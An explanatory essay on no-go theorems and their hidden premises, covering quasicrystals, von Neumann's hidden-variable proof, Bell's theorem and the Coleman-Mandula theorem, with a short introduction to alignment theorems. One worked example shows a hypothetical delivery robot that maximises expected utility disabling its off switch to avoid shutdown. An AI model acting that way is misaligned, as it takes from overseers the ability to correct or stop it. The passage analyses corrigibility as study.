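# Hidden premises in AI alignment theorems, and what overturned no-go theorems in physics teach about them

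## What a no-go theorem is and where its premises can hide

A no-go theorem is a theorem offered as proof that a goal cannot be reached. The term is used mostly in physics, but similar results now exist in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Since about 2015, alignment researchers have proved theorems about whether an AI system will let people switch it off, whether it will tend to gather power, and whether anyone could verify in advance that it is safe. Several of these results are discouraging at face value. How far they apply to real AI systems depends on their premises, which here means everything the proof relies on, including its definitions and its choice of mathematics.

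Some no-go theorems in physics had correct proofs but still misled people for years, because one premise did not hold in the real world and hardly anyone had examined it.

### Valid proofs and true conclusions

An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true, which is the standard definition given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*. Checking a proof line by line establishes that it is valid, but not that its premises are true of any particular object.

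Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is valid, but it depends on a premise about parallel lines that holds on a flat surface and fails on a globe. A path from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles, or 270 degrees in all. The difference is small enough to ignore when surveying a field, but it matters when navigating across an ocean.

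That premise is now well known. The premises that cause trouble are the hidden ones. A premise is hidden if the proof doesn't state it, or if the proof states it but no one notices that it is doubtful where the theorem is applied.

### The five parts of a no-go theorem

The philosopher Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, took such results apart to see what they can imply. On his analysis a no-go theorem has five parts:

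- The goal (G) is whatever someone hopes to achieve, such as a theory that fills in what quantum mechanics leaves out.
- The substantive assumptions (P) are claims about the subject matter that enter the derivation. Dardashti calls them physical assumptions, but the same slot exists outside physics.
- The background assumptions (B) are well-supported claims that stay out of the derivation and may clash with its result.
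- The framework (F) is the setting of the proof: pure mathematics, a particular theory, or a simplified model.
- The mathematical structure (M) comprises the objects that represent the assumptions, for instance a type of algebra or a set of probability axioms, along with the methods and the logic of the derivation.

Dardashti's definition says that a no-go result exists if and only if something derived from P, represented by M, within F, contradicts G or B. We must then reject at least one of the five (¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬M). Dardashti intends this more as a map of research directions than as strict logic, because the parts depend on each other and "denying" a framework just means moving to a different one.

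Faced with a no-go theorem, people usually give up the goal. According to Dardashti, they do this because the goal is the one part nobody has achieved yet, while the rest looks like settled science. That doesn't justify the habit, because the proof doesn't show which part is weakest. Two researchers who trust the premises to different degrees can therefore accept the same proof and draw different conclusions from it.

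Even giving up the goal takes care, since a proof that rules out a demanding goal may not rule out a weaker one. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023) give an example in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*. In the mid-1990s, the US Forest Service had to plan land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest with an oil company, local industries and government units, who disagreed. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no voting procedure can meet all of a short list of fairness conditions. The Forest Service carried on with joint planning anyway, and its plans became more sustainable. It needed a decision that the parties would see as fair and not challenge, which did not require the kind of procedure that Arrow had ruled out.

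### Why Dardashti calls them "go theorems"

Dardashti draws five lessons about no-go theorems. Their structure is more complex than people usually spell out. A no-go theorem does not determine which of its parts to give up. It therefore has no unique implication. Its mathematical structure deserves more attention than it gets. Finally, no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", or lists of the routes still open.

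The last lesson rests largely on the one about mathematics. To conclude from a theorem that the goal is impossible, one would have to be certain of everything else in the theorem, and the mathematical structure is the hardest part to be certain of. An experiment can show that a given structure is too narrow to describe some phenomenon, but it doesn't rule out the more general structures, and nobody has a complete list of those. The words "at first" matter because a researcher who drops a premise may run into a new no-go theorem or absurd consequences, which would make the original impossibility more credible.

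One can object that this makes no-go theorems look too easy to escape. Any theorem has premises to deny, but denying one may not lead to a solution. Dardashti's historical cases are also mostly theorems that physicists later got around, so they don't show how often no-go theorems fail. Some impossibility results still hold, such as the one against perpetual-motion machines. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 thesis on AI, takes much the same approach as Dardashti, treating its sixteen formal results as engineering specifications. It acknowledges that impossibility results would count against this approach if their only practical lesson were to avoid the problem entirely.

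Bell's theorem is probably the best case of a no-go theorem that has held up. In 1964 the physicist John Bell considered two distant parties who each choose between two measurements. In the simplest later version, every measurement gives +1 or −1. If only a shared past explains any match between their results, and their choices are free, then a certain sum of four average correlations cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts up to 2√2, about 2.83. Experimenters have measured values above the limit of 2 over several decades, and later tests closed all the major loopholes. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, conclude that no theory that explains the results by unseen local facts (a local hidden-variable theory) can describe nature. People had also stated the theorem's premises and argued over them for decades.

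*Bell's go theorem* (Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa, 2026) keeps Bell's ideas about cause and effect but replaces the mathematics that represents reality. In the usual mathematics, each possible state of the world includes an answer to every measurement, even measurements that nobody could perform together. The replacement drops this assumption and gives up part of classical probability. Local causality, restated for this setting, is then compatible with correlations up to 4, the largest value the sum can take. The drawbacks are considerable. The construction does not yet cover the whole of quantum theory, and it has to assume that the parties cannot signal to each other, which the standard framework derives. The experimental results are unchanged, but physicists now have a wider range of premises they might give up in response to them.

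### A theorem about crystals

The crystallographic restriction concerns lattices, which are patterns of points that repeat at equal steps. A pattern has n-fold symmetry if a turn of 360/n degrees leaves it looking the same. Square tiles have 4-fold symmetry and a honeycomb has 6-fold.

Take a lattice in the plane, and pick two steps, a and b, such that every lattice point is a whole number of a's plus a whole number of b's from the origin. Suppose that a turn through the angle θ about the origin carries the lattice onto itself. The turned step a must end on a lattice point, so it equals pa + qb for whole numbers p and q. The turned step b likewise equals ra + sb. The rotation, written as a matrix in terms of a and b, therefore has only whole-number entries:

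| | turned a | turned b |
|---|---|---|
| amount of a | p | r |
| amount of b | q | s |

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, here p + s, which is a whole number. Describing the same rotation with different axes does not change the trace. With ordinary perpendicular axes, both diagonal entries of a rotation matrix are cos θ, so the trace is 2cos θ. This means 2cos θ is a whole number, and since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the only possible values are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. These correspond to no turn and to turns of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees, which give 6-, 4-, 3- and 2-fold symmetry. A 5-fold turn is 72 degrees, and 2cos 72° is about 0.618, so no lattice has 5-fold symmetry. In three dimensions the trace is 1 + 2cos θ, and the same angles are allowed.

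On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, a materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, was examining a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. An electron beam passing through an ordered solid scatters into a pattern of sharp spots. Shechtman counted ten spots in a ring and wrote "10 Fold ???" in his notebook. An axis of 5-fold symmetry produces such a ring, but so can twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together like slices of a pie and imitate a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman traced every spot to a single grain, and he saw the whole pattern again when the beam was focused on an area 20 nanometres across, too small to hold multiple twins (Physics Today, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals*, 2011).

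Physics Today's *Forbidden fivefold symmetry may indicate quasicrystal phase* explained at the time why this was so shocking. Only a crystal was supposed to produce sharp spots, and a crystal could not have 5-fold symmetry. The theorem supports the claim about symmetry if crystals are periodic, but nobody had proved the claim about sharp spots, and it was wrong. The physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt, who did not know about Shechtman's data, had been studying three-dimensional versions of Penrose tilings, which fill a surface with two shapes and never repeat. They calculated that such arrangements would also scatter a beam into sharp spots, and their predicted pattern closely matched his. They called the new solids quasicrystals.

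A Penrose tiling is a counterexample model, meaning a constructed case that achieves the goal because one premise fails. The goal here was an ordered arrangement with 5-fold symmetry, and the failing premise was exact repetition. The tiling dates from 1974, years before the alloy. In 1981 the crystallographer Alan Mackay warned that such a pattern "might go unrecognized if unexpected".

The premise survived so long because it was part of what the word "crystal" meant. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) traces the link between order and repetition to René Just Haüy's work of 1784, and quotes the classical definition of a crystal as a "regularly ordered, repeating three-dimensional pattern". Lifshitz's *What is a crystal?* (2007) observes that crystallographers used order and periodicity as synonyms, and that a century of their literature contains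 proofs about "crystals" that hold only for periodic ones. Researchers had early warning from modulated structures, whose distortions do not match the repeat of the underlying lattice, but they could treat these as slightly modified periodic crystals and so keep the definition.

Resistance to the discovery was stubborn, but some of it was reasonable. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling insisted that the samples were twinned cubic crystals. Shechtman's early samples were small and imperfect, and an ordinary crystal with a very large repeating unit could have produced a similar diffraction pattern. Opinion turned after 1987, when An-Pang Tsai and colleagues found a stable quasicrystal that they could grow into large, nearly perfect grains. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography redefined a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", meaning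 one with distinct spots. The union reworded the definition again in 2021, and according to Brock's *Change to the definition of "crystal" in the IUCr Online Dictionary*, the union's members still regard the wording as interim.

The theorem is still true of periodic lattices. Crystallographers also used lattices to describe the new solids. A six-dimensional lattice can have the symmetry of Shechtman's alloy, and a suitable projection of it into three-dimensional space gives a quasicrystal. In Dardashti's terms, crystallographers kept the goal and changed the mathematical structure.

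### Three ways for a premise to go unnoticed

Periodicity went unnoticed because it was part of the definition of "crystal", and a premise hidden in a definition may be the hardest kind to catch. "No crystal has 5-fold symmetry" sounded like a finding about solids, but it partly followed from how the word was defined. The remedy is to check whether the definition fits everything people actually use the word for.

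Sometimes nobody states the premise. The Coleman–Mandula theorem of 1967, which limits how symmetries can combine in particle physics, depended on one type of algebra that was not among its listed conditions. To find such a premise, someone has to write out the proof in full detail, or build a counterexample model and work backwards from it.

In other cases the premise is stated openly but looks harmless. The classic example is John von Neumann's 1932 proof against hidden variables in quantum mechanics. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected to one of its formal assumptions within a few years, but most physicists kept trusting the proof until the 1960s. The difficulty in such cases is as much social as logical, because somebody has to take the stated premise seriously.

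### The vocabulary of alignment theorems

Alignment theorems use a small set of terms, which a parcel-delivery robot can illustrate. An agent is anything that selects actions in response to its situation, such as the robot. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, for example "at a red light, wait". A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, say 10 for "parcel delivered" and 0 for everything else, and researchers use these numbers to score policies.

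Outcomes are usually uncertain, so we calculate an option's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a short cut gets the parcel there 90% of the time and the main road 80% of the time, their expected utilities are 9 and 8. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, here the short cut.

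Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, are useful for many different final goals. For example, a robot needs to stay switched on whether its goal is to deliver parcels, make coffee or prove theorems.

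A short calculation shows how these two ideas conflict. Suppose the robot scores 10 for delivering the parcel and 0 if it is switched off. There is a 30% chance that someone switches it off on the way, and delivery is otherwise certain. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the robot can disable the switch first, it loses 1 point but delivers the parcel for certain. That is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so a maximiser disables the switch. Now suppose the designers award 8 points for an accepted shutdown. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the same maximiser leaves it alone. Both calculations are valid. They differ only in the score for shutdown, and both depend on the premise that the robot maximises expected utility.

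## 1932 to 1966: von Neumann's proof against hidden variables in quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. If a physicist prepares a thousand particles identically and makes the same measurement on each, the results will generally differ, and the theory predicts roughly how many particles will give each result, but not which ones. Hidden variables are hypothetical extra facts about each particle that would determine its result in advance. A similar idea had already worked for gases, whose pressure turned out to be the average effect of huge numbers of molecules, each with a definite position and speed. If hidden variables exist, the probabilities in quantum mechanics may likewise reflect only our ignorance of them.

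The mathematician John von Neumann took up this question in his 1932 book *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*. He considered ensembles, large collections of systems prepared in the same way. If hidden variables existed, one could in principle sort an ensemble into groups in which every quantity has a single exact value. Von Neumann called such groups dispersion-free and set out to prove that they cannot exist.

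### Four premises and a proof

Quantum mechanics represents each measurable quantity by a Hermitian operator, which for simple systems is a small matrix. A measurement can give only one of the operator's eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the matrix. Experimenters can measure two quantities together only if the two operators commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

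Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out von Neumann's four premises under his own labels:

- A′: Every quantity R has an average, Exp(R), over any ensemble. If R can never be negative, neither can its average.
- B′: Averages add. For any numbers a and b, Exp(aR + bS) = a Exp(R) + b Exp(S), even if nobody can measure R and S together.
- I: Each quantity corresponds to exactly one Hermitian operator, and each operator to one quantity. Functions carry over, so the square of a quantity corresponds to the square of its operator.
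- II: The operator for the sum of two quantities is the sum of their operators.

The proof depends on B′. The premise is trivial for quantities that one can measure together, because the sum is then one reading plus the other. Von Neumann knew that otherwise the sum needs a separate experiment. His example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which is the sum of a part that depends on momentum and a part that depends on position. Nobody can measure both parts at once, so physicists work out the total from the frequencies of light that the atom emits. In quantum mechanics, the average of the total still equals the sum of the parts' averages, and von Neumann required the same of the hypothetical dispersion-free groups.

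He derived from the four premises that every ensemble has an operator U such that Exp(R) = Tr(UR), where Tr is the trace. This is the standard quantum rule for averages. *Hidden Variables* (Golub and Lamoreaux, 2024) gives the next steps in modern notation. In a dispersion-free ensemble nothing varies, so the average of a square equals the square of the average, or Exp(R²) = Exp(R)². If R is a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, then R² = R. Exp(R) therefore equals its own square and must be 0 or 1. But the trace rule also makes Exp(R) change smoothly if we gradually change the question. Since it can't jump between 0 and 1, all these questions must get the same answer.

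An electron's spin shows why that is absurd. Measuring the spin along any direction gives one of two results, +1 ("up") or −1 ("down") in suitable units. If we gradually turn the direction until it points the opposite way, the answer to whether the spin is up along it should stay the same throughout. But "up" along the reversed direction is "down" along the original one, so one answer must be yes and the other no. Dispersion-free groups therefore cannot satisfy all four premises.

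Von Neumann's second argument was that an ensemble in a pure quantum state cannot be split into groups with different averages. It also applies the trace rule to the groups, so it depends on the same premise.

### Two spin components that do not add up

*Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993) gives a simple example of what B′ demands. Measuring an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular directions, x and y, gives +1 or −1. In quantum mechanics, the sum of these two components equals √2 times the spin along the diagonal halfway between them, so measuring the sum takes a magnet in a third position and gives +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. But adding two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only give 2, 0 or −2, so no definite values for the three quantities can add up as B′ demands.

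The averages do add up. Suppose that every electron in an ensemble has spin +1 along x. The average along x is then 1, and the average along y is 0, because the two results are equally likely. Along the diagonal, quantum mechanics predicts "up" for 85.4% of electrons and "down" for 14.6%. The average of the sum is 1.41 × (0.854 − 0.146) = 1, which equals the sum of the two averages, 1 + 0.

In a dispersion-free group, each quantity has a single value, which is also its average. If averages must add, as B′ requires, then these values must add too, which they cannot do. Assuming B′ for dispersion-free groups therefore already rules them out.

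### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher who had studied under Emmy Noether, published this objection in 1935. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She accepted that averages add in any ensemble whose members share a wave function, the mathematical description of a quantum state, because quantum mechanics implies it. But if physicists discovered a new feature and used it to sort the members further, nothing shows that averages would still add within the sorted groups. She concluded that the proof was circular, because assuming that they would still add means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove.

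Her objection had almost no visible effect. In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, reviving an idea that Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927. In Bohm's theory a particle always has a definite position, and its wave function guides its motion. If the starting positions follow the usual quantum probabilities, so do the results of all later measurements.

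Bohm's theory is a counterexample model, as the Penrose tiling was for crystals. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, uses one of Bohm's examples to explain why von Neumann's proof does not rule the theory out. A particle in a closed box can be at rest, even in a high-energy state. Measuring its momentum changes the wave function, which sets the particle moving, and the result is one of two equal and opposite values with equal probability, as quantum mechanics predicts. But the measurement has not revealed a momentum that the particle already had, so there is no reason to expect the measured value of a sum of quantities to equal the sum of their measured values.

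Bohm knew that his theory escaped the proof, but he did not clearly identify the premise it violated. He wrote that von Neumann had considered "an excessively narrow class of hidden parameters", and he seemed to suggest that some of the hidden variables must belong to the measuring apparatus. *Bell and von Neumann* (Bernstein, 2011) reports that Bohm's colleague Basil Hiley later said the two of them had studied the proof for a few years without fully understanding it until John Bell explained it. A counterexample shows that at least one premise fails, but identifying which one takes further work.

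In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, Bell (1966) called the additivity of averages "a quite peculiar property of quantum mechanical states". He argued that there is no reason to demand it of each dispersion-free group separately, because the groups have to reproduce it only when mixed back together.

He also built a much simpler model than Bohm's, for a single spin. Each electron carries a hidden number λ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the direction of measurement and the direction in which the electron was prepared. For angles up to 90 degrees, the result is +1 if λ is greater than −c/2, and −1 otherwise. (For larger angles, take the result for the reversed direction and change its sign.) The share of +1 results is then (1 + c)/2, exactly as quantum mechanics predicts. For electrons prepared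 with spin +1 along x, the model gives these results:

| Hidden number λ | Share of electrons | Spin along x | Spin along y | The two added | Sum as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| −0.354 to 0 | 35.4% | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| −0.5 to −0.354 | 14.6% | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ in every row but have the same average. Every electron has a definite result for every measurement, and B′ holds for the whole ensemble but not for any of the groups.

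Bell also found a premise that nobody had stated in a stronger result, which follows from a 1957 theorem by the mathematician Andrew Gleason. This result seems to repair von Neumann's proof, because it requires averages to add only for quantities that can be measured together and still excludes dispersion-free groups for any system with at least three distinguishable states. But Bell wrote that the danger was "not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions". The result depends on the premise that measuring a quantity gives the same value whatever else is measured alongside it. Different combinations of measurements need different apparatus, and the value might depend on the apparatus.

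In 1993 Mermin called the additivity premise "silly". He had chosen the word before learning that Bell had called the proof silly in a magazine interview. Von Neumann wanted a relation to hold on average, and he ensured this by requiring it to hold in every case, which is sufficient but not necessary.

### What von Neumann did prove

Some philosophers of physics think this verdict is unfair. Bub argues that B′ is a definition, not an assumption. Since nobody can measure R and S together, von Neumann had to say what "R + S" means, and he defined it as the quantity whose average is always the sum of the two averages. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees and concludes that B′ cannot be false. On this reading, the theorem excludes only hidden-variable theories in which the quantities with definite values match the operators of quantum mechanics as I and II require, so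 it does not exclude Bohm's theory.

Von Neumann's caution supports this reading. He wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say his result had done away with causality, and that quantum mechanics might even be false. Bohm heard that von Neumann considered the new theory correct and "even elegant", and Dieks finds no sign that von Neumann felt refuted by it. Golub and Lamoreaux note that the English edition of the book says "prove" where the German has *prüfen*, which means "to test or examine". The translation may have misled some English readers, but Hermann probably read the original.

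Mermin and Schack reply that premise II already defines R + S as the quantity whose operator is the sum of the operators for R and S. Given that definition, B′ is a claim that can be false. They think von Neumann blamed I and II for the contradiction and overlooked B′.

Both sides accept the mathematics, and part of their disagreement is only about which premise to count as failing. In the table above, "the two added" satisfies B′ by definition, but it is not what the diagonal magnet measures, so II fails. "Sum as measured" is the quantity that II specifies, but B′ fails for it. Either way, a hidden-variable theory has to give up one of the premises, and it can do so without changing any prediction of quantum mechanics.

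The defence works less well for von Neumann's informal conclusion that the established results of quantum mechanics "can never be re-derived" with the help of hidden parameters, because Bohm re-derived them. Bub and Dieks have a good case that the theorem is correct and worth having, but von Neumann's informal conclusion goes further than the theorem supports.

### Why the objection went unheard

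One explanation is von Neumann's authority. The physicist Frederik Belinfante wrote in 1973 that it had stifled the search for hidden-variable theories for nearly two decades. Caruana quotes this judgement in *John von Neumann's 'Impossibility Proof' in a Historical Perspective* (1995), but also records challenges to the proof by the mathematician George Temple in 1935 and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1944, so Belinfante overstated the effect. De Broglie's case is better evidence, because he admitted after Bohm's papers appeared that he had been giving the theorem too wide a scope. As late as 1963, Jauch and Piron called the proof a "rather decisive answer" in *Can Hidden Variables be Excluded in Quantum Mechanics?*. On the next page they conceded that additivity is hard to justify for quantities that one cannot measure together, but they took this as a reason to build a stronger proof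 of the same conclusion.

Physicists also welcomed the conclusion, since most had already accepted that quantum mechanics was irreducibly statistical and the proof seemed to confirm it. According to Dieks's account of her correspondence, Hermann sent an early version of her essay to several leading physicists in 1933, and Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read it. Von Weizsäcker immediately agreed that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics, but he thought that physical considerations made one very unlikely. After long discussions with Heisenberg, Hermann came to share that view. Even von Neumann may not have relied mainly on his proof. His friend Eugene Wigner recalled that the true reason von Neumann rejected hidden variables was that every scheme he could think of had some unreasonable feature.

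A third possibility is that few people read either text closely. Hermann's essay appeared in a little-known philosophical series, and her four-page summary for a major science journal did not mention von Neumann. His book had no English translation until 1955. Bell first learned of the proof from a 1949 book by the physicist Max Born, and a German-speaking colleague, Franz Mandl, later explained it to him. According to *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014), the mathematicians Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker doubted the additivity premise when they read the proof in 1961, which suggests that a careful reader could find the weak point.

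The welcome conclusion is probably the best-supported explanation, since it also accounts for the people who did read Hermann.

### Bell's theorem and its remaining premise

In Bohm's theory, when two particles interact, the motion of one can depend instantly on the position of the other, however far apart they are. Bell wondered whether every hidden-variable theory had to be like this, and he answered the question with what is now called Bell's theorem. He proved it after writing the 1966 paper but published it first, in 1964, because the earlier manuscript sat in a drawer at the journal's office for more than a year.

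The theorem limits how strongly the results of two distant parties can be correlated. Its main premises are locality, which means that neither party's result depends on what the other chooses to measure, and measurement independence, which means that the hidden variables are not correlated with those choices.

Suppose that the hidden variables of a pair of particles fix the results a and a′ for one party's two measurements, and b and b′ for the other's. Each is +1 or −1. By locality, b is the same number whether the first party measures a or a′. Now consider

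ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the whole expression is 2 or −2. Its average over many pairs therefore cannot exceed 2, a limit that quantum mechanics violates.

Each pair of particles yields only one of the four products, so experimenters must estimate the four averages from different pairs and combine them. Combining them is valid only if the hidden variables have the same distribution in all four sets of pairs, which measurement independence guarantees. Like von Neumann, Bell combined the results of measurements that nobody can make together, but Bell derived the rule for combining them from premises about cause and effect, which people could examine and test.

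Early experiments exceeded the limit of 2 but left loopholes. If the two stations were too close together, a signal no faster than light could have carried information about the measurement on one particle to the other. If the detectors missed many particles, the ones they detected might not have been typical. In 2015 groups in Delft, Vienna and Boulder each closed both loopholes in a single experiment. The Delft group used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. They finished each pair of measurements before light could cross that distance, and they counted a result from every trial. Over 245 trials they measured a value of 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20.

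These results do not refute Bohm's theory, which gives up locality. A theory could instead keep locality and give up measurement independence, a position known as superdeterminism. No experiment can completely exclude it, because a common cause in the distant past might have influenced both the particles and whatever the experimenters use to choose their measurements. In 2018 a team led from Vienna used the colour of light from two quasars to choose the measurements. The light had left the quasars at least 7.8 billion years earlier, so any common cause would have to be older than that.

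Most physicists still accept measurement independence, largely because other experiments rely on a similar assumption. In a drug trial, for example, researchers assume that the coin toss deciding who gets the drug has no hidden connection with which patients would recover anyway. A defender of superdeterminism has to explain why such a connection would appear in Bell experiments but not in drug trials.

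## 1964 to 1998: two theorems of particle physics and how they were avoided

In 1967 and 1981, particle physicists proved two no-go theorems that most of their colleagues treated as final. Other physicists later achieved at least part of what each theorem seemed to rule out, first by changing the algebra and then by redefining a symmetry. Neither change depended on a new experimental discovery.

### Spacetime symmetries and internal symmetries

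A symmetry of a theory is a change that leaves its laws unchanged. Some symmetries act on space and time. An experiment gives the same results if we move it, turn it or carry it out on a smoothly moving train. Together these changes form the Poincaré group. Internal symmetries exchange one type of particle for another without changing places or times. The strong nuclear force, for example, acts almost identically on protons and neutrons, so exchanging them is a symmetry of that force, called isospin.

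The two are easy to combine trivially, so that neither affects the other. In the early 1960s physicists wanted more than that, and Dardashti describes two motives. One was to explain why the neutron is slightly heavier than the proton, at 939.6 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit for particle masses) against 938.3. If isospin commutes with movements through space and time, meaning that their order does not matter, the two particles must have equal masses. If the operations instead fail to commute by an amount k, a short calculation gives m_p² = m_n² − k² for the proton and neutron masses, and a k of about 49 MeV would produce the observed difference.

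The other motive was unification. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had used an internal symmetry called SU(3) to sort the known particles into families, including one of eight particles with spin 1/2 and one of ten with spin 3/2. Spin is tied to the spacetime symmetries, so putting both families into a single larger one would require mixing internal and spacetime symmetries. A larger symmetry group, SU(6), combined them. A spin-1/2 particle has two spin states and a spin-3/2 particle has four, so the new family had 8 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 56 members. But SU(6) was nonrelativistic, and attempts to build a relativistic version failed.

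### From McGlinn to Coleman and Mandula

Physicists describe a continuous symmetry by its generators, which are infinitely small versions of its transformations. The commutator of two generators, [A, B] = AB − BA, measures how much their order matters. In a Lie algebra, the commutator of any two generators is again a combination of generators. For example, swapping the order of a small turn about the x-axis and a small turn about the y-axis changes the result by a small turn about the z-axis.

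In 1964 W. D. McGlinn proved that, under three assumptions, internal and spacetime symmetries combine only trivially. He assumed that the combined Lie algebra contains no generators beyond those of the two original algebras, that the internal generators commute with rotations and changes of speed, and that the internal algebra is semisimple. The internal generators must then commute with translations too. A short proof starts with the commutator of an internal generator and a translation. This commutator must behave like a direction in spacetime, and only translations do, so it equals the translation multiplied by a number, possibly zero, that depends only on the internal generator. Multiplying by two numbers gives the same result in either order, so the number is zero for the commutator of any two internal generators. Every generator of a semisimple algebra is a combination of such commutators,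 so the number is zero for every internal generator.

The first assumption looked too strict, so in 1965 Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh allowed any larger Lie algebra with a finite number of generators. He found four possible cases. One was McGlinn's trivial combination. The other three allowed real mixing, but he argued that they made no physical sense. One needed translations in more than four dimensions, for example, and another interfered with the mathematics that guarantees real values for measured quantities. In Dardashti's terms, the mixing was now mathematically possible but contradicted background assumptions about physics.

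Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula removed the limit on the number of generators in 1967. They also moved from pure algebra to the S-matrix, a table of the probability amplitudes for every possible outcome of a collision. Their theorem concerns any connected group of symmetries of the S-matrix that meets five conditions:

1. The group contains the Poincaré group.
2. All particles have positive energy, and only finitely many types of particle lie below any given mass.
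3. The amplitude for two particles to bounce off each other is an analytic (very smooth) function of their energy and of the momentum they exchange.
4. At almost all energies, any two particles scatter.
5. The generators have a particular mathematical form, as integral operators in momentum space.

The conclusion is that the group is a trivial combination of the Poincaré group and an internal one. Coleman and Mandula called the fifth condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped that someone would weaken it. They defended the third by saying that most physicists believed it was true of the real world.

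A simplified example shows how the third and fourth conditions work. Two equal particles collide head-on along the x-axis, each with momentum p, and fly apart at an angle θ to that axis. Conservation of energy and momentum leaves θ free. Suppose that a new symmetry, mixed with those of spacetime, also conserved the sum of the squares of their momenta along x. This sum is 2p² before the collision and 2p² cos²θ afterwards, so θ would have to be 0 or 180 degrees. The amplitude would be zero at every other angle, and an analytic function that is zero over a range is zero everywhere. The particles would therefore never scatter, contrary to the fourth condition. *Extended supersymmetry and its applications in quantum mechanical models* (2012) points out that the theorem does not apply in a world with only one dimension of space, where there is no scattering angle.

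According to *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century*, Coleman and Mandula pointed out another limit: their result would not follow for the Galilean group, which describes space and time without relativity. That fits the success of the non-relativistic SU(6) symmetry.

The theorem ended most work on the problem. Dardashti found one exception, a 1969 paper in which R. Mirman argued that the impossibility theorems had no physical relevance. Another physicist published a rebuttal two years later.

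### The premise about algebra

Besides the five conditions, Coleman and Mandula took for granted that an ordinary Lie algebra represents the symmetries, so that generators combine only through commutators. This was the premise that failed. Locality and causality have physical arguments behind them, but *Flavour and Higgs physics near the Fermi scale* (2013) observes that there seems to be no particular physical reason for the Lie algebra assumption.

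Graded Lie algebras are more general because they also allow generators that combine through the anticommutator, {A, B} = AB + BA. Supersymmetry has generators of this type, usually written Q, which turn bosons (particles with whole-number spin, such as photons) into fermions (particles with half-integer spin, such as electrons) and back. The anticommutator of Q with its conjugate is a translation through space and time, so supersymmetry cannot be separated from the symmetries of spacetime. Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, more than ten years before the theorem.

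Three groups arrived at supersymmetry for different reasons, and none was trying to refute Coleman and Mandula. In 1971 Yuri Golfand and his student Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow wanted to account for the weak force's different treatment of left and right. In 1972 Dmitry Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov hoped to explain why the neutrino had no mass, as people then believed. In 1974 Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino extended a two-dimensional symmetry from string theory to four dimensions. According to Dardashti, the groups used graded Lie algebras without explicitly realising it, and none of their original papers mentioned the theorem. Wess and Zumino noted the apparent conflict in a footnote to their next paper, explaining that their algebra "is not an ordinary Lie algebra".

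In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius proved a repaired version of the Coleman-Mandula theorem that allows graded Lie algebras. *Generalization of the Coleman-Mandula Theorem to Higher Dimension* explains that they could reuse most of Coleman and Mandula's ideas. The new theorem permits supersymmetry but restricts the extra generators to spin 1/2, which *A New Insight on Physical Phenomenology* (2020) lists as its first consequence. The theorem also depends on a choice of algebra, and *Novel possible symmetries of $S$-matrix generated by $\mathbb{Z}_2^n$-graded Lie superalgebras* (2025) extends the search to algebras with more than one grading.

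Supersymmetry combines spacetime symmetry with something new, but not with the internal symmetries that physicists had started from, so how far it reached the original goal is debatable. The generators that combine through commutators still form an ordinary Lie algebra, so the 1967 theorem applies to them directly. Isospin is one of these symmetries, and it still commutes with translations. Supersymmetry therefore does not explain why protons and neutrons differ in mass, which physicists now attribute to the quarks inside them and to electric forces. It also does not place the eight spin-1/2 particles and the ten spin-3/2 particles in one family.

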